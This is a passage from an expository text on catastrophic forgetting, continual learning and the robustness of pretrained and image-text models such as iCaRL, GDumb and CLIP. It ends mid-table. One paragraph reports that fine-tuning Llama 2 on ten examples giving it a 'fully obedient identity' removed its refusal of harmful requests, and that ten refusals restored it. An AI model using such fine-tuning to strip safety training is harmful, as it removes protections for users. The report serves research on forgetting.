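1. It trains the network on the new images and the stored ones together. For the new classes, the loss rewards correct labels. For the old classes, it rewards the network for reproducing the scores it gave before the update, a technique called distillation.
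2. It chooses which new images to store, adding them one at a time so that the average features of the stored images stay close to the average for the whole class. To make room, it deletes the images of each old class that it chose last.
3. It labels a test image by comparing its features $\varphi(x)$ with the average features $\mu_y$ of the stored images in each class:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \lVert \varphi(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

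This rule avoids the biases in the output layer. The averages also stay up to date because iCaRL recalculates them from the stored images whenever the features change.

Rebuffi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all stages of training.

| Classes per batch | Full iCaRL | iCaRL with an ordinary output layer | Stored images only | Distillation only |
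|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 44.4% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 61.5% | 64.5% |

With two classes per batch, adding the stored images to ordinary training worked as well as the full iCaRL method. Adding distillation but keeping the ordinary output layer lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, perhaps because each of the 49 updates copied some errors from the one before. The stored images were clearly essential for small batches, but the other parts of iCaRL helped more when the batches were larger and the network was updated less often.

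The 68.6% in the last row is the average of iCaRL's accuracy on the first 50 classes, which is an easier test, and its accuracy on all 100. It therefore isn't equivalent to the 68.6% scored by the network trained on all the classes at once.

### Starting again from a small sample

If stored images prevent most of the forgetting, the rest of the procedure might be unnecessary. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested this in *GDumb* with a deliberately simple method. GDumb stores images as they arrive, up to a fixed number, and keeps the classes as balanced as it can. When someone needs a classifier, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone. The new network starts without the previous network's weights, so there is no old knowledge to overwrite.

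In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests below, each method had to tell all the classes so far apart:

| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, using each new image only once unless stored | 200 | 35.0% | Best: 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, same rules | 1,000 | 61.3% | Best: 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 batches, with repeated use of each batch | 2,000 | 45.2% | iCaRL: 58.8%; BiC: 63.8% |
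| CIFAR-100, starting with 50 classes and adding one at a time | 1,000, rising to 2,000 | 58.4% | iCaRL: 44.2%; PODNet: 61.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are final accuracies, and the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over the stages of training. BiC corrects the bias towards recent classes, and PODNet is designed for many small updates.

GDumb's success on CIFAR-10 counts heavily against the methods it beat, because they trained on every image in the stream and still did worse than a network trained on only 1,000 of them. The rules partly explain this, since the other methods could use most images only once, while GDumb could train on its stored images repeatedly. When the rules let every method use each new batch repeatedly, iCaRL and BiC learned a good deal from images that GDumb had discarded.

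Adding one class at a time reversed the ranking of GDumb and iCaRL. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that bias-correction methods do well with a few large batches but deteriorate over many updates. GDumb avoids this build-up of errors, but it can't learn from images it doesn't keep. A method that loses to GDumb on a test has not yet shown that it benefits from images it saw but did not store.

### What it costs to keep the old classes

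When Rebuffi and colleagues defined class-incremental learning, they required a method's memory and computation to stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as the number of classes rises. This excludes the simple solution of storing all the training data and retraining on it. GDumb meets the memory limit, but it must train a new network each time someone wants an updated classifier.

Retraining once can be quick. Prabhu and colleagues measured 60 seconds for GDumb in one set of tests, compared with 250 seconds for EWC on a faster processor. But a small sample needs many passes. In their further tests on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, accuracy was 7% after eight passes, 22% after 64 and 28% after 256, which amounts to 512,000 presentations of an image. iCaRL makes 70 passes over at most 4,500 images when it adds five classes, or about 315,000 presentations. The two methods therefore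 need similar amounts of computation when a classifier gains a few classes at a time. For a robot that needs a new classifier after every unfamiliar object, retraining from scratch would take far more computation than a small update.

Storage also matters more in some uses than in others. Two thousand CIFAR images take up about 6 megabytes, and Rebuffi and colleagues point out that thousands of compressed images need no more space than a typical network. A wildlife project that owns its pictures and adds a few species a year can usually keep all of them and retrain on everything, which is the most reliable remedy. A hospital may have to delete its patients' photographs, however cheap disk space is. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also object that the storage needed for replay grows with the number of tasks. A fixed storage limit avoids this but leaves fewer images for each class as classes are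 added.

Retraining on everything still produces a closed-set classifier. Prabhu and colleagues define the general problem with an extra label for images from unknown classes, but GDumb does not use that label. They also observe that popular methods all assume that test images come from the training distribution. A classifier that learns to recognize foxes and still recognizes coyotes can label a jackal as one or the other.

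### Starting from pretrained features

The accuracies above date from 2020 or earlier and come from networks without pretraining, so they aren't current records. Many later methods start from a pretrained model, which already has features for a wide range of images. French's review described an early version of this idea. In experiments with highly regular data, interference disappeared when researchers first trained the network on a random sample of that data.

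If the pretrained features are good enough, one can leave them unchanged and train only a new output layer. In 2024, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues compared networks trained continually on a stream of images with a simpler alternative, a fixed random transformation of the pixels followed by a linear classifier. The random features worked better than the learned ones. With pretrained models and no stored images, training only a linear classifier on their fixed features beat most methods that kept adjusting the model, according to Precog's summary of the work, *Random Representations for Continual Learning*.

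These results suggest that many methods damage useful features more than they improve them. They don't show that a network never needs new features, because the comparison with random features only covered networks that saw images in a stream and could store few or none of them. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a network that froze its features after the first batch of classes did worse than one that kept learning with distillation. The frozen network had learned its features from only a few classes, while a pretrained model has usually seen far more.

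High scores from pretrained models should also be interpreted with caution if the pretraining data included the supposedly new classes. The scores may show how well the model labels objects it can already distinguish, which is useful but easier than learning a new distinction.

Fixed features protect the old classes, but they can't separate a new class from an old one if both have the same features. Suppose the shop scale keeps its two features and labels fruit by the nearest class average, which is 2 and 1 for apples and 1.9 and 0.9 for nectarines. Adding nectarines doesn't change the apple average, so what the scale learned about apples is preserved. But an ordinary apple with features 1.92 and 0.93 is now closer to the nectarine average, so the scale labels it a nectarine. Correcting this requires a feature that distinguishes the two fruits, and training the network to produce one brings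 back the risk of forgetting the old classes.

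## Fine-tuning large pretrained models: what is lost and what survives

A large pretrained model can learn several new classification tasks in turn and forget little of each, yet lose much of what it could do before fine-tuning. Size and pretraining therefore reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. Some abilities that seem lost return after a little retraining, so a drop in test scores doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

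### Larger pretrained models forget less

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained three vision transformers and five ResNets on the full ImageNet database, about 14 million images. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five. While learning the second group, the smallest transformer, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind, a ResNet-18 lost nearly 40% with ordinary training, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay.

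Pretrained models also start with higher accuracy, which might have explained why they forget less. To check, Ramasesh and colleagues shortened the first round of fine-tuning until the pretrained ResNets were only as accurate on the first group as ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained ResNets still forgot much less.

Among the ResNets trained from scratch, larger ones did not clearly forget less. But the larger ResNets were deeper rather than wider, and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width has a large effect on forgetting. According to the summary in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of weights.

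Pretraining may help by giving different classes more distinct features. The average feature overlap between classes from the two groups was 0.907 for a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pretrained one, where 0 means no overlap. This fits the earlier finding that training on one class does little harm to another if their features barely overlap.

The main test was fairly easy, because each group of classes had its own output layer. In another test, the labels stayed the same but the animals and objects they covered changed, so that "aquatic mammal" first meant dolphins and later whales. Model size and pretraining helped in that test too. Neither test required a model to add new classes to a single list.

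The models also lost much of their accuracy on their original task. The table shows their accuracy on the roughly 26,000 ImageNet categories before and after they were trained on another task.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest transformer | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
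| Largest ResNet | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

*Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 pretrained on TinyImageNet quickly forgot that task as it learned CIFAR-100 in batches. But even near-zero accuracy on the old task doesn't show that the useful features are gone, because the old output layer may just no longer fit them. Training a new output layer on ImageNet would show how much information the features still hold.

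### Why studies disagree about size

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found instead that forgetting got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. It suggests that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. A model that falls from 70% to 50% has lost more than one that falls from 40% to 30%, but it still scores higher.

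Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, removed this difference by pretraining language models of several sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuning them on Spanish text until they reached the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. But a small model forgot more when they pretrained it for longer.

They attribute both results to spare capacity. A model that is nearly full has to overwrite some of what it has stored to learn Spanish. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so their model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They trained it on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 17,000 per weight.

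Ramasesh and colleagues had found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in image models. Both findings could be right if the image models still had plenty of spare capacity, though neither paper tests this.

The pretraining method also affects how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with a method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. The researchers pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. At equal performance on the new data, the models pretrained with the sharpness-aware method forgot less, although their pretraining loss was no better and sometimes worse. The comparison is well controlled, but the models are tiny by current standards.

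### When fine-tuning damages good features

A fine-tuned model can also get worse at unusual examples of the task it is learning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer. In one test, models learned the label "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and were tested on brown bears and polar bears. In another, they learned from sketches and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. The table gives average accuracy.

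| Method | Ordinary test images | Out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for the models trained on sketches, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing scored 79.7%. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the new images closely matched the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, which was built to imitate CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing scored 82.7%.

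A model with three weights shows how the damage happens. Suppose it should output 2 for one unit of either visual pattern, A or B. Pretraining has produced a good feature, A + B, so the model only has to learn to multiply it by 2. The new output weight starts at zero, and the fine-tuning images contain A but never B.

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output weight | Output for A | Output for B |
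|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Fine-tuning raises the output weight and the weight on A together, and stops when their product is 2. The weight on B doesn't change, because no training image contains B. The output weight is now large enough for A, because the weight on A also grew, but too small for B.

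The remedy is to train in two stages:

1. Keep the pretrained features fixed and train a new output layer.
2. Starting from that output layer, fine-tune all the weights.

In the example, the first stage already gives the right answer for A, so the second has no error to correct and does not change the feature. Real networks still have some error after the first stage, but much less than with a random output layer. In the animal test, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. The change was larger for ordinary images, as the theory predicts, though the difference is small. In the second stage of the remedy, the features moved by only about 0.001.

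Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap with linear probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using out-of-distribution images, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing. Linear probing loses its advantage if the pretrained features are poor. All these tests use the same labels as training, so they do not show whether either method helps a model reject an animal that isn't among those labels.

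### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy needs no change to the training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) fine-tunes an image-text model in the usual way and then averages each of its weights with the original value:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 gives an averaged weight of 0.3. The averaged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one on images with changed conditions, and remained accurate on ordinary images.

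The fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a poor one, because the same position in each can hold a different feature. The averaged network is a single model that takes no longer to run than the original. But engineers still have to choose $\alpha$, and the best value may depend on conditions they haven't seen.

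Weight averaging also works for language models. Long fine-tuning on mathematics makes a model's first answer more accurate but its repeated attempts less varied. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged weights from early and late in training, which kept the accuracy and restored much of the variety. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which averaging reduced the forgetting caused by training on human feedback.

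### Knowledge that is still there

A language model's score can fall to zero for three reasons. Suppose it used to answer correctly with "May 28, 1952" when asked for someone's date of birth.

| What changed | Possible new answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost the fact. | "July 3, 1960" | Retrain it briefly on questions about other people. The right date does not return. |
| The model kept the fact but no longer uses it to answer. | "Boston" | The same retraining brings the date back. |
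| The model answers in a different format. | "28/5/1952" | Accept any correct way of writing the date. |

A test that requires an exact match marks all three answers as wrong.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, separated the first two cases by inventing people whose details a model could not have learned elsewhere. They pretrained a model on details of 100,000 of these people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones.

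Within 150 steps of the final training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy once on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end. The retraining questions did not contain the test answers, so the model must have kept nearly all of those facts. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

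The two accuracies were measured differently, but this doesn't weaken the result, because the 96% comes from the stricter measure. An answer had to match in full to count towards the 96%, while only its first token had to be right to count towards the 10%.

The example from safety training is less convincing. Training Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its score for resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then restored the score to about 99%. But refusing is a simple habit, and the model may have learned it again from those ten refusals. A useful control would be to use the same refusals to train a model that had no earlier safety training. Birthdays are better evidence because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

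Other results suggest that such recoveries are common. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that Llama models sometimes regained performance on earlier tasks while learning later ones. According to the table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues traced most of the decline in performance after training on a series of tasks to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

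Knowing that the facts survive does not make it easy to keep them in use. In the experiment with invented people, these were the final accuracies on the old questions for versions that also learned the new ones almost perfectly:

| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13% |
| Replaying questions and answers that the model generated | 19% |
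| Freezing the layers nearest the input | 44% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 77% |

Freezing layers limits what the model can learn. In a test where models had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

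Any method can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so researchers trained dozens of versions of a model with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics.

The explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose is that supervised fine-tuning moves the model further from its original behaviour than the task requires. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on questions from the new task:

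$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi$ is the same for the fine-tuned model. Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one:

| Model | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer | Drift |
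|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the correct answer the model was already more likely to give, while training on supplied answers made it switch to the other correct answer.

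To test the idea thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned both digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an image of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, even when they counted changes to important weights more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation does. For the language models, the drift accounted for 71%.

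Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, which used digits, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the least drift, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

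Lai and colleagues, in a concurrent paper, argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it also penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones still caused little forgetting, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

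They also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution closest to the original model. The proof measures distance with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting slightly less well, at 93%. They do not know why drift on the new task harms old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also cannot teach a model an answer it never produces, such as the name of a species it has never encountered, because there is no correct answer to reward.

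The weak link between weight changes and forgetting fits results for low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that models fine-tuned this way still forget, and that neither stopping early nor changing the number of trained weights prevents it. In one comparison by Marek and colleagues, a model fine-tuned with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one with full fine-tuning.

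### Replaying a model's own text

A language model can generate text similar to its training data, so it may not need stored examples for replay. Marek and colleagues generate such text before fine-tuning and add a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ is the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's predictions for each token of the generated text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can learn the new task freely as long as its predictions on the old kind of text stay the same.

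Their most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion weights. To get general text from it, they prompted it with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the added term prevented almost all of that loss.

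With the KL term, replaying another model's training data worked as well as replaying the model's own text. But training the model to predict that data in the ordinary way made it forget more than using no replay, perhaps because it was learning two new kinds of text. These tests cover only part of what such a model can do, so it could have lost other abilities that they didn't measure.

The success of generated text seems to conflict with the 19% that Zheng and colleagues measured for replay with generated questions. In their experiment, nearly half of the generated examples contained invented answers, and the model trained on them as if they were true. With the KL term, an invented fact should do less harm, because the model only has to keep the probabilities it already had. That would explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same facts.

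## Image-text models trained on the web: does more data close the gap?

Image-text models trained on the web are much better than ImageNet networks at recognising familiar objects in unusual styles and settings. Much of the improvement comes from the many web images in those styles and settings, so pictures that were out-of-distribution for an ImageNet network are often in-distribution for a model trained on the web. More data has narrowed the gap, but rare and altered objects still cause errors.

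### Adding a category by writing its name

The best-known of these models is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 images and their captions, and adjusts both networks to make each image's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of the other captions in the batch.

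The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To use CLIP as a classifier, somebody writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a pear". If $u$ stands for the image's numbers and $v_k$ for those of phrase $k$, the probability of category $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(u,\,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(u,\,v_j)}}$$

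where $s$ is a scaling factor that CLIP learns during training, up to a limit of 100. This is the softmax function again, with the phrases supplying the weights that an ordinary classifier keeps in its last layer.

Suppose the shop scale uses CLIP with $s = 100$, and a customer puts a nectarine on it. The cosines in the table are invented.

| Name | Cosine with the photo | Probability if the list has three fruits | Probability after adding "nectarine" |
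|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.27 | 0.992 | 0.018 |
| Pear | 0.22 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Lemon | 0.20 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Nectarine | 0.31 | not on the list | 0.982 |

Adding the name corrects the error without changing any weights, so the model doesn't forget anything. But CLIP is still a closed-set classifier for whatever list it receives. If the list omits "nectarine", CLIP classifies the fruit as an apple with a probability of 0.99. Adding the name helps only if the model learned during training what nectarines look like.

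Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images with text by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, keeping up to 20,000 images for each. The searches covered every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the database of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its categories. CLIP, the model they trained on these images, matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

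Researchers call this zero-shot classification, meaning that the model received no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. The model very likely saw the kinds of objects in that dataset during training when their names were among the searches, although the term can suggest otherwise.

### The line that ImageNet networks follow

CLIP attracted attention partly because it broke a pattern of classifiers losing accuracy on new test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Although the categories were the same, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

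The ranking of networks hardly changed between the old test images and the new ones, and each point gained on the old test brought more than one point on the new one. If years of research had tuned networks to the old images, the top networks should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder, and that networks could not cope with even this small change.

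Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data rise together for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap pictures. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the networks lie close to a line, even if they differ in design, amount of training data or length of training. Training on more images of the same kind moves a network along the line but not above it.

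To compare models fairly, researchers therefore measure how far a model lies above the line, which they call its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these networks score about 12 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, while the CLIP models score about 6 points lower. At 75% on the old test, an ordinary network would score about 63% on the new one and a CLIP model about 69%, so the CLIP model's effective robustness would be 6 points.

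The line is an observed pattern that does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on changed data. For example, to fit a fox mislabelled as a coyote, a network may have to rely on an irrelevant detail such as a rock, which could do little harm on images from the same camera but a lot on images from another. The paper also proves a lower limit on a linear model's error under these conditions.

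Anyone who picks the model with the best score on familiar data is assuming that the line holds. Where the training labels are unreliable, that model might be a poor choice for a new site. Effective robustness also depends on the line, so it means little where ordinary models don't form one.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from ImageNet networks in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five explanations separately.

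| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Earlier studies trained networks on random subsets of the same data | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not |
| Captions instead of labels | Train on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with either their original captions or their labels | Both kinds of model followed about the same line, far below CLIP |
| The wording of the category phrases | Try more than a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model | Any gain came with lower accuracy, as if one had mixed in random answers |
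| A loss that matches pairs | Train other networks with similar losses on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| A different source of images | Train on about 15 million Flickr images, using very little of the text | About as robust as CLIP trained on the same images and all their captions |

In the last test, the network first learned features from the Flickr images without their captions. The researchers then labeled 1.7 million images by searching the captions for ImageNet category names, and fine-tuned the network on those labels as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

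Researchers concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of the robustness of image-text models. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on a wide range of images without paying anyone to label them.

The experiments are good evidence against the other four explanations, but the training distribution could help in two different ways. Varied images might teach a network features that also work on kinds of picture it has never seen, or the collection might already include the kinds of picture in the tests.

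### Taking the drawings out of the training data

Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by removing some images from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and retraining CLIP on the rest. The first such experiment seemed to support real generalisation, but a stricter one by some of the same researchers suggested the opposite.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's own training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in LAION, but 35% of those without similar images there.

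To remove this advantage, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each sketch, as measured by CLIP's features, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images in a version of LAION that had no repeated images and included the ImageNet training set.

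Deleting images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Ordinary ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, so the deleted images explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

But the researchers acknowledged that deleting the sketches most like those in the test leaves many others. If the test has a sketch of a dog, the collection can still contain sketches of cats, from which a network could learn how a few lines represent ears and fur.

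Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, and found that at least 6.4% of the images in a collection the 2023 study had pruned for six test sets at once were still renditions.

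They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier identified as photographs, and on other collections of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after they removed images of the wrong type from each.

| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
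| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when it was trained without them as when it was trained with them. The model trained only on photographs was the best of the four at recognising photographs, so poor training in general doesn't explain its low accuracy on renditions. Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on randomly chosen images.

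The paper calls the out-of-distribution generalisation of such models an "illusion", which goes a little too far. An accuracy of 17.8% is still far better than guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so training on photographs does help somewhat with renditions. On the other hand, the researchers set the classifier to be right about 98% of the time when it labelled an image a photograph. The 57 million images could therefore include a million or more that were not photographs, and accuracy might be lower without any renditions in the training data.

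The two studies are compatible because near copies of the test images help a little, while other images in the same style help a lot. Collecting examples of a style is therefore an effective remedy, but only for that style. All these tests used familiar categories, so they concern covariate shift.

### How often the model has seen the object

Categories also differ in how well the web covers them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets. They estimated how often each concept appeared in five public training collections, counting an image only if its caption named the concept and a tagging model detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

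Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

If $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 10 percentage points, a concept with 100 training images would have an accuracy of 30%, one with 1,000 would have 40%, and one with 10,000 would have 50%. Going from 30% to 40% would take 900 more images, but going from 50% to 60% would take 90,000 more. Most concepts in the collections were rare, and the same ones tended to be rare in all of them, so combining web collections may not help much with rare objects.

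The trend might arise only because common concepts have more training images that resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and retrained CLIP on the rest. The trend remained, and it also appeared when they trained on entirely synthetic images and captions.

However, the main result compares different concepts, so it does not show the effect of adding pictures of one concept. Rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. An unusual type of aircraft is both rarer than a pizza and easier to confuse with something else. The formula also can't describe an object with no training images, because zero has no logarithm. The study is strong evidence that success on common objects is a poor guide to success on rare ones, but weaker evidence about entirely new objects.

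For a wildlife project, the trend suggests that CLIP will be best at naming common species, which are also the easiest to get labelled pictures of.

### Familiar parts in unseen combinations

A model could be trained on many green things and many pears but no green pears. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even LAION-400M contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations of an object and an attribute. The researchers trained models from scratch on images of single objects, varying the number of images, the number of values for each concept (such as how many colours) and the number of combinations.

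Training on more values and more combinations improved recognition of unseen combinations, but training on more images of the same combinations did not. This fits the results for drawings, where replacing some photographs with renditions helped far more than adding photographs.

The paper also proves that very few combinations can be enough if a network's features have the right structure. Suppose the features of a picture are the sum of a part for the colour and a part for the object:

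| Picture | Colour part | Object part | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
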